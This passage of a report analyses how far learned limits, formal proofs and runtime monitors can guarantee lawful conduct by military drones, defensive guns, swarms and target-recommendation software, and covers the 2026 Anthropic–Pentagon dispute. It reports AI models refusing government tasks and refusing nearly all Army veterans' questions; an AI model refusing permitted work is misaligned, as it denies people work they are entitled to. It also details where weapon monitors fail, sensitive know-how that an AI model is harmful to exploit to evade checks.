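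| Number of checks, each missing 1% | Forbidden attacks missed out of 10,000, if independent | If a tenth of each check's misses have one shared cause | If all misses have one shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | about 11 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.01 | about 10 | 100 |

In the middle column, a second check removes almost 90% of the misses, and a third removes hardly any of the rest. The engineers would do better to find the shared cause of the remaining misses than to add a fourth check.

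Independence also takes many trials to test. By the 3/n formula, evaluators need about 300 clean trials to show that one check misses less than 1%, so they need about 600 for two checks. To show directly that the pair misses less than 0.01%, they need about 30,000. An engineer who instead multiplies the two 1% rates gets 0.01% from the 600 trials, but only by assuming that the checks fail independently.

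It is much cheaper to list what the checks have in common:

| Shared cause | Checks that can fail together | A check that would probably still work |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated target record | Monitor, and the officer who approves the target | Recent satellite images |
| Darkness | Two recognition networks that use the same camera | Infrared camera |
| False satellite signals | Trained steering and release check | Camera images matched to a map |
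| Wrongly written rule | Monitor, and the proof that it follows the rule | Lawyers trying the rule on known cases |
| Pressure to strike quickly | Two officers in the same headquarters | Reviewer outside the chain of command |

The outdated record of the school in Minab belongs in the first row. Checking planned targets against public maps would add a source with a different origin, though those maps can be outdated too.

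### Several vehicles and several limits

Even if engineers prove that a monitor will keep any two drones apart, three drones under the same monitor can still collide. Suppose drones must stay at least 50 metres apart, and each can change its speed by at most 5 metres per second every second. One drone hovers in a narrow valley, and another approaches from the left at 20 metres per second, 70 metres away. If the approaching drone brakes and the hovering drone accelerates away, both at the maximum rate, the gap shrinks to exactly 50 metres and then grows, so this pair is safe.

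Now a third drone approaches from the right at the same speed and distance. It forms a safe pair with the hovering drone for the same reason, and with the drone on the left because each needs 40 metres to stop, which leaves them 60 metres apart. But the hovering drone is between them, so it is at most 30 metres from one of them. A monitor that checked each pair separately would find no problem until it was too late.

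*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) calls such a region a "leaky corner". Finding leaky corners without redoing the analysis for all the limits together is an open problem, and analysing every combination of vehicles takes too much computation. Ten drones form 45 pairs, but 1,013 groups of two or more.

Choi and colleagues instead combine training with a safety filter:

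1. A learned policy steers each vehicle so that it seldom comes close to several others at once.
2. If others do come close, a program picks the neighbour that poses the most urgent risk of collision.
3. A filter built on barrier functions adjusts the vehicle's course to avoid that neighbour.

They phased the filter in gradually during training, because a filter that intervenes too much keeps the policy from exploring. They tested the system on small Crazyflie quadcopters and in simulations of dense air-taxi traffic, and report that it significantly reduced conflicts without adding much travel time or distance. The filter's guarantee covers only one pair of aircraft at a time, so the system relies on training to keep larger groups from forming, and nobody has proved that training will always do so.

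Airliners' collision-avoidance systems also assume that each conflict involves only two aircraft. Air traffic planning normally ensures this, but an enemy who scatters a formation of drones could easily create conflicts among three or more.

Different kinds of limits can also conflict. For example, a drone may be able to avoid a collision only by crossing a border. Engineers can rank the limits so that the filter relaxes the least important one first, but the right ranking depends on the circumstances. During a ceasefire, a commander would probably rather lose two drones than enter a neighbouring country's airspace, but might decide the opposite if one of the aircraft had a crew. A commander rather than a programmer should therefore set the ranking.

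### After the monitor hands back control

A monitor that overrides a learned policy can leave the policy less able to fly the aircraft afterwards. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied policies with memory, which drones need because their sensors miss things. They simulated an aircraft that flies towards a destination at constant speed and steers to avoid others, with traffic data that is sometimes late or missing. Occasionally an outside supervisor takes over the steering, as a remote pilot or a runtime monitor would.

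The policy's memory keeps updating during an override, but it records the results of manoeuvres the policy did not choose. Conrad and colleagues found that the memory then held less usable information about the task, and that the risk of collision rose after the policy regained control. They suggest the problem can sustain itself, because a distorted memory changes how the policy steers, and the resulting flight path distorts the memory further.

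They then designed three networks that take information about the override as input. The best one had 74% fewer collisions after an override than the ordinary network and 69% fewer mission failures caused by overrides. It flew just as well as the ordinary network when there was no override. The simulated aircraft only turns left and right in a flat plane, so the problem might be worse or milder in a real drone.

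The handback problem is a second reason for engineers to count how often a monitor steps in, along with the dependence on the filter seen in the Air Force Research Laboratory's spacecraft study. For an armed drone, they could add a rule that forbids weapon release for a set time after each override. A monitor can enforce this because it controls the release, though only tests could show how long the drone needs to recover. If the drone needs 30 seconds and the monitor overrides it every 20 seconds, the rule would prevent it from ever firing.

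### Who may change a rule

Many people can change the patrolling drone's limits. Lawyers and engineers write the constraints from the law of war, a commander's staff write the rules of engagement, the operator sets the area and time window, and someone maintains the list of hospitals. If the drone or its headquarters uses a model from an outside company, that company has also trained limits into the model.

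Arkin's ethical governor requires two-key permission for changes to its law-of-war constraints, so one careless officer or one hacked account can't delete the hospital rule. But the independence problem applies to people as well as software. If both keyholders answer to a commander who wants the strike, the second key adds little protection. Giving that key to a legal adviser who reports to someone else would add more protection, but approval would take longer and require a working radio link.

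Changes that can only block attacks need fewer safeguards than changes that permit them. One medic's report might be enough to add a hospital to the list of protected sites, while removing one should require two people and a written reason. An enemy could report imaginary hospitals around its ammunition depots, so staff would still have to review additions afterwards. The principle fails on a ship under missile attack, where a stricter limit on its gun can get the crew killed.

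Staff may also need to suspend a limit temporarily, as operators could in the spacecraft study. A suspension is less dangerous if it applies to one named limit, leaves a record of who ordered it, and expires automatically, so that a limit an officer switches off in an emergency is not still off days later.

The proof of the release check still holds if someone moves the boundary, but not if they rewrite the rule itself, for example to allow shots outside the area at high-value targets.

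### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about whether a supplier may set limits stricter than the law. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the account Anthropic gave in a petition to the federal appeals court in Washington. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

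In March 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which kept defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the government normally reserves this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. It also quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He argued that the company is a supply chain risk if the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude for the things they need.

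The two sides therefore disagree about how much Anthropic prohibited. Michael may have been describing the company's terms before it narrowed them, or he may dispute that it narrowed them at all.

Courts have ruled differently on the two designations, which rest on different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one as a violation of the First Amendment, finding that the Pentagon wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other by a 2–1 vote (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute behind this second designation covers manipulation by "any person", so the court did not require hostile intent.

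On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings before.

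The military kept using Claude in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. As of September, officials planned to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). When asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities".

The Pentagon can reasonably argue that laws and elected governments, not a software company, should decide how a country fights. Commanders are responsible for their attacks, and one who loses a tool during an operation because of a supplier's policy may have to use a less accurate one. But "any lawful use" limits the military less than it seems to, because no treaty bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon is the first judge of whether its own uses are lawful. A supplier may also know better than its customer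 how often its model fails.

Much therefore depends on the reason for the limit. If a supplier bans a use because its model is unreliable, the ban could lapse once tests show that the model is reliable enough, but if the supplier objects on moral grounds, no test result will settle the disagreement.

OpenAI also reached an agreement with the Pentagon in late February 2026. By the company's account at the time, the contract allows all lawful purposes, but the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to those rules as they then stood, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by changing its policy. This protection is limited because the 2023 directive doesn't specify how much human judgment it requires. OpenAI also provides the models only through the cloud, where it runs its own safeguards,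 so a drone that has lost its radio link couldn't use the models.

Neither company's ban on autonomous weapons matches any of the four test rules. The bans concern who decides on an attack, not whether the attack is lawful. A drone that obeyed all four rules without human involvement could still violate the bans, and a strike on a hospital might comply with them if an officer had approved it.

### Contract terms and technical limits

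A clause in a contract doesn't stop a weapon. It gives the supplier a right to complain, sue or stop supplying, usually long after the event. Technical limits act at once, but they differ in who controls them:

| Limit | Who can change it | What happens when a user goes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Both parties, by agreement | Nothing immediately |
| Refusal learned in training | The supplier, or anyone who has the weights and the skill | The model usually declines, but users may find a way around it |
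| Filter in the supplier's cloud | The supplier, at any time | The filter blocks the request if it recognises it |
| Monitor that the military runs | The officers with authority over its rules | The monitor blocks the action if it recognises the breach |

Contract terms also depend on predicates that someone has to judge, such as whether surveillance counts as "mass" surveillance. A supplier may never learn how staff on a classified network use its model.

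The appeals court considered the two kinds of limit together. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited times when the model had supposedly refused government tasks, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. The majority concluded that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no further access to the model.

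Anthropic objects that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The majority's reasoning could apply to many AI suppliers, because every developer that trains a model to refuse harmful requests leaves limits in it. The Pentagon's technical worry is still legitimate, since nobody can tell from a model's weights which requests it will refuse, and some public models refused nearly all of the Army veterans' questions.

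A military that wants control over the limits on its AI could write them into a monitor that it runs itself, where lawyers can read them and officers with the right authority can change them. It could then ask suppliers to disclose known refusals and test for others before deployment. This would not settle the dispute over autonomous weapons, since a monitor that the Pentagon controls enforces only the limits that the Pentagon chooses.

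### How far projects follow the Pentagon's own guidelines

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for models free from suppliers' "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That leaves the law and the Pentagon's own guidelines as the main limits. The guidelines include six "Responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memorandum. These tenets cover matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

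GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including projects on automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the answers:

- Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The other seven said someone would.
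- Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not.

All ten projects had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance. The answers date from the summer of 2025, before the new strategy, and some projects were at an early stage. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026. GAO cautioned that ten projects can't show how common these problems are.

Of the three findings, the missing requirements matter most for the approaches described here. Engineers write a specification from a project's requirements, and without a specification they have nothing to prove and a monitor has nothing to enforce. The number of projects with identified risks is harder to interpret, since the four teams that reported none may have looked less carefully.

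The tenets are also weaker than they sound. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. Hegseth argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

The department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and a council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 planned efforts to put the tenets into practice were incomplete in April. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. Officials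 had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The services and agencies carry out the guidelines themselves, so whether a new armed drone gets checkable limits depends largely on the team that builds it.

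## What can be guaranteed for each type of military system

The patrolling drone is only one kind of military system, and the three approaches give stronger or weaker guarantees for others. Four questions account for most of the difference:

- How narrow are the operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, targets and opponents for which the evidence is meant to hold?
- Can the system's sensors establish the facts behind the rules?
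- How much time is there to check before the harm occurs?
- Does the system have a lawful fallback if a check fails?

The Pentagon's categories of autonomy depend on who picks the target, not on how much can be guaranteed about the weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). An automatic gun over open water can therefore have a stronger guarantee than a missile whose operator picked the target from a blurred image.

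### Defensive guns and missiles

The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a radar-guided gun that finds, tracks and fires at targets, then checks whether it has destroyed them, all without human help, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). At 4,500 rounds a minute, it empties its magazine in about 21 seconds.

The Phalanx's operating conditions are narrow, since it mostly engages fast objects heading for a ship. Radar measures their speed and direction well but doesn't show whose they are. Time is the main problem. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), a Navy article, describes threats "seconds from impact" and responses faster than human reactions. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* lists what a human supervisor needs: awareness of the situation, enough time, and a way to intervene. A Phalanx crew can switch the gun off but will rarely have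 time to decide whether to, so the main human decision is when to switch it to automatic.

In 1991, USS Missouri launched chaff, clouds of material that confuse a missile's radar, during an Iraqi missile attack. The Phalanx gun on USS Jarrett, two to three miles away and in automatic mode, fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with about four rounds, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. Nobody was hurt. In 1996, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down the American aircraft towing its practice target. Both airmen ejected, and investigators eventually blamed human error, according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Proving the gun's software correct would not have saved that aircraft, because the crew had the gun aimed at the wrong object.

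Engineers can prove that the gun never fires into blocked sectors, a version of the area rule, if the readings of the ship's heading and the gun's angle are accurate. The Missouri's damage shows that the sectors must also cover the places where missed rounds land. The same proof can cover a listed hospital on shore. According to NavWeaps, the land-based Phalanx fires shells that self-destruct in the air to reduce the risk to civilians. Some will presumably fail to self-destruct, and only tests can show how many.

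Besides missiles, the current Phalanx can engage helicopters and small boats, whose crews can surrender. The Navy's description of the gun does not suggest that it could recognise a surrender. Restricting automatic fire to objects that move like missiles, as described earlier, gives only a statistical guarantee, because the gun may misclassify some objects. Officers also have to judge proportionality when they switch the gun on, which is fairly easy on the open ocean but much harder in a busy strait.

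The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 illustrate the weakness of that statistical claim. Besides misclassifying the British Tornado, the software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) found that operational tests had already revealed classification errors, but developers had not fully fixed them, and crews' training did not cover them. The Army thus had evidence about how often the system might be wrong, but that evidence did not reach the people who relied on the system. In December 2024 the crew of a US warship made the same kind of mistake, shooting down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea that they took for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026).

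Some defensive systems have a better fallback. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where an incoming rocket will land and can suggest letting it fall if it threatens nothing important, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). Phalanx rarely has that option, because it protects the ship that the missile is about to hit.

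### Munitions that home on a signature

Some munitions find their target by a signature, such as a radar signal or the heat of an engine. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, described a radar-homing missile to the podcaster Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The pilot launches it at what he believes is an enemy radar, and after a certain distance it turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody controls it after launch. Horowitz noted the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital.

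The Israeli Harpy also homes on radars but searches for them itself, which makes the range of possible targets far larger. If a missile can strike any radar within 2 kilometres of where the pilot expects one, the target area is about 13 square kilometres. If a circling munition can strike any radar within 20 kilometres of its patrol point, the area is about 1,260 square kilometres, and it may search for much longer. The Harpy's smaller relative, the Mini Harpy, can stay in the air for 120 minutes, according to *Slippery Slope* (2021), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX.

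These munitions are easier to analyse than drones that recognise targets in images. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the Harpy as predictable because it relies on simple tracking functions. People programmed the Harpy's behaviour, so constraint learning has no role in it.

Compliance with the area and hospital rules can be proved if the munition knows its position and the time, and carries an up-to-date list of hospitals. The margin around each hospital must also allow for the seeker's error. A one-degree bearing error misplaces a radar 10 kilometres away by about 175 metres, so the margin has to be larger than that. The position error shrinks as the munition gets closer, so the munition should repeat the check during its dive for as long as it can still turn away.

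No approach can guarantee compliance with the rule against attacking people who surrender, because a radar signal does not show what the crew is doing. Switching off the radar may stop an attack, but some missiles store the radar's last position and keep flying toward it. The proportionality judgment depends on what the commander knows at launch, and it becomes less reliable the longer the munition circles. A runtime monitor can at least end the search at the time limit.

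The ICRC (2022) recommends limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, and limiting the duration, area and scale of use. An air-defence radar fits that description of a target well, but it can stand on a civilian building, so the limit on target type doesn't protect the people inside.

### Drones that search for targets among civilians

Horowitz also described a munition that flies to an area, turns on a camera and uses an image classifier to look for Russian tanks, rejecting one image after another until it finds a match. Russia's Lancet is the closest widely used example. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that it has been widely deployed in Ukraine and "reportedly" includes AI-based targeting. Public sources don't make clear how often it chooses a target by itself.

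A more limited form is last-mile autonomy. An operator steers a Ukrainian attack drone towards a target, and if Russian jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, the drone continues alone. At 100 kilometres an hour, it can fly for up to 36 seconds while nobody can stop the attack if a bus arrives or the crew tries to surrender. But the operator has normally seen the target before losing the link, so the drone only has to follow a known vehicle, not decide whether it is a lawful target.

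A drone that searches for targets on its own compares well with Phalanx on two of the four questions. It usually has minutes to check a target, and it can hold fire and go home. But its operating conditions vary more, since it may fly over an empty trench line in the morning and a village in the afternoon. The facts it needs are also harder to sense. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72, so even a perfect recogniser of tank shapes can't always tell whose tank it has found.

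A release check like the one described earlier, which does not use the classifier, can still be proved to enforce the area and hospital rules. Training can reduce breaches of the surrender rule on average, and tests can bound how often a monitor misses a surrender, but only among people who resemble those in the tests. As in the earlier village example, even an accurate recogniser can be wrong about most of the people it flags. For proportionality, a proof can show that a monitor correctly compares forecast casualties with a ceiling, but any guarantee about the forecast itself is at best statistical.

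### Swarms

In 2016, three US Navy fighters released 103 small surveillance drones called Perdix. SIPRI's 2017 study described them as one of the largest swarms to operate in the open without central control. In another exercise that year, 13 Navy boats supervised by one operator surrounded and harassed an enemy vessel. All the swarms SIPRI identified were still being developed or demonstrated at the time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues have since listed Hivemind, software by the American company Shield AI that can coordinate drone swarms, as deployed.

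A central planner can control a swarm and find good solutions quickly, but it needs a lot of bandwidth and fails if the enemy jams it. The drones can also divide the work among themselves by voting or holding auctions, which needs less bandwidth but may take several rounds. Human supervision is limited in both cases. If each of 103 armed drones proposed one target within ten minutes, a single operator would have less than six seconds for each target.

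Engineers can prove separately that each drone obeys the area and hospital rules, so that part of the guarantee holds under jamming. Limits on the group are harder to guarantee, because no drone knows what the others are doing once the links fail. One solution is to divide a limit before launch. If a commander allows ten expected civilian casualties across five drones, each gets an allowance of two. Engineers can then prove that the forecast total never exceeds ten, even without communication, provided that the drones' attacks don't combine to cause extra harm. However, a drone must refuse an important attack expected to cause three civilian casualties, even if the other four drones have used none of their allowance.

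The surrender rule creates a problem specific to swarms. After one drone destroys a truck, a second may arrive and see a vehicle that still resembles a target, with wounded people beside it. The swarm can prevent a second attack by assigning each truck to one drone, or by banning another strike on the same spot until an operator approves it, but both measures rely on messages getting through. If each drone is confined to its own sector, the ban no longer needs a communication link, but each drone would also need to remember where it has fired to avoid repeating its own strike.

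### Software that recommends targets

Israel's Lavender and Gospel became the best-known target-recommendation systems during the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, while Gospel marked buildings as targets. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, mainly to check that it was a man, although they knew about 10% of its identifications were wrong.

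The Israeli military rejected this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It also said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and Israeli directives.

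The two accounts differ most on how carefully people checked the names, and outsiders can't settle this without records of the reviews. One officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but at 20 minutes each, ten officers would need about four months of ten-hour days.

Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass the legal review that the Protocol requires for new weapons. They see the design as less of a problem than how militaries use the software, because it produces so many targets so quickly. They also warn that a review can become outdated when the use changes. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later adapted it for targeting.

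A check on the software's output can't guarantee lawful use, for the following reason:

1. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.
2. An output check examines the recommendation, such as a name, a location and a score.
3. Two officers can receive the same recommendation, and one may investigate it properly while the other approves it unread.
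4. The output check gives the same answer in both cases, so it can't tell whether the officer met the duty.

A higher volume of recommendations can also increase the number of wrong strikes, even when the software stays the same. Suppose 10% of its recommendations are wrong. Officers who review 300 carefully and catch 80% of the errors approve 276 strikes, of which 6 are wrong. If they rush through 1,000 and catch only 20%, they approve 980, of which 80 are wrong. Total strikes grow 3.6 times, while wrong strikes grow more than 13 times. These rates are invented, but wrong strikes will grow faster than total strikes whenever higher volume makes reviewers less careful.

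A monitor on the approvals is more useful. It could hold back a target until the officer has opened the underlying intelligence, and cap the number of approvals per shift. An officer can still open a file without reading it, and a commander under pressure can raise the cap. Evaluators can also plant wrong recommendations, as suggested for staff agents. If officers reject all 60 planted recommendations, the formula for clean runs gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 5% of similar errors. The result applies only to officers working at the pace used in the test.

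As with a staff agent's draft orders, compliance with the area and hospital rules can be proven for the coordinates in a recommendation, but a monitor can verify only that someone recorded a proportionality judgment. The software cannot guarantee compliance with the surrender rule, because a person may surrender hours after an officer approves the strike.

### The types compared

The table gives the strongest useful claim for each combination and the assumption most likely to fail. The labels follow the strengths of guarantee described earlier. "Statistical" means a bound from tests, and "average only" means a limit set in training.

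| System type | Constraint learning | Formal verification | Runtime monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive guns | None, because people program the criteria | Provable: never fires into blocked sectors, if heading and gun-angle readings are right | Statistical: fires only at missile-like objects, if test targets resemble real ones |
| Signature-homing munitions | None, because people program the criteria | Provable: never dives on a listed hospital, if position and list are right | Provable: stops searching at the time limit, if the clock is right |
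| Searching drones | Average only: few forbidden attacks, if the war resembles the training | Provable: area and hospital rules, if position, target speed and list are as assumed | Statistical: holds fire at a surrender, if people resemble those in the tests |
| Swarms | Average only: few breaches by the group, if the enemy behaves as in training | Provable: each drone keeps to its sector and allowance, if position is right | Statistical: group-wide limits hold, if enough messages get through |
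| Recommendation software | Average only: few wrong recommendations, if new cases resemble old ones | Provable: no order without a logged approval, if every order goes through the software | Statistical: officers catch errors, if planted errors resemble real ones |

A cell marked "provable" covers only the rules it mentions. The claim about recommendation software, for example, would be true even if every logged approval had taken two seconds.

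### Can searching drones ever meet the bar?

Supporters of a ban start from how targets are chosen. SIPRI, presenting a joint report with the Red Cross, identified the main concern as weapons "triggered by the environment", whose user doesn't know or choose the specific target. If commanders must weigh the harm and advantage of each attack, they can't do so for an attack they don't know will happen. The Red Cross seeks a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and proposes confining the others to places such as those without civilians. SIPRI (2024) leaves open whether autonomous weapons can ever be used where civilians are present.

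Supporters also doubt that governments will keep to strict conditions. According to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, senior officials can waive the reviews in Directive 3000.09 "in cases of urgent military need". A searching drone is likely to be most tempting in those cases.

The opposing case compares the drone with the weapons a military would otherwise use. Horowitz argues that existing autonomous and homing weapons are more accurate than the area bombing of the Second World War, which generally makes civilian casualties less likely. A commander who shells a map square doesn't know who is in it either, and can't stop a shell already fired when a bus appears. Horowitz holds that a person remains responsible for every use of force, and that an autonomous weapon is ready when it is at least as good as existing ones.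 He adds that commanders have a strong incentive to field reliable weapons, because unreliable ones endanger their own forces.

The comparison with area bombing is sound, but it mostly shows the benefit of guiding a weapon to a target that a person chose. It is weaker evidence that civilians are safer when the weapon chooses the target. Patriot is a counterexample to the argument from incentives. The Army had strong reasons to avoid shooting down friendly aircraft, and its tests had revealed the classification errors, yet crews went to war without training on those errors. The incentive to protect enemy civilians is probably weaker than the incentive to protect friendly aircraft.

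The two sides disagree partly because they apply different standards. If the law requires a person to judge each specific target, no test result can make a drone that searches for targets alone acceptable. If a person may instead judge a type of target within a limited area and time, the question becomes empirical. Suppose crews attack the wrong vehicle in 2% of engagements. About 150 drone engagements without such an error would show, at 95% confidence, that the drone errs no more often than the crews under the same conditions. But researchers would need a reliable error rate for crews, which militaries seldom publish, and would have to repeat the comparison wherever conditions differ.

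SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report with the Red Cross, suggests narrowing those conditions through human supervision and controls on the weapon's parameters and environment. A drone that attacks only tanks, for an hour, over a stretch of front that civilians have left, could plausibly meet the empirical standard. One that targets fighters on foot in a village could not, because of the errors described earlier. Even the first drone depends on headquarters being right that the civilians have left. Some people, often elderly, stay in front-line villages after an evacuation, and a drone searching for tanks would not be looking for them.
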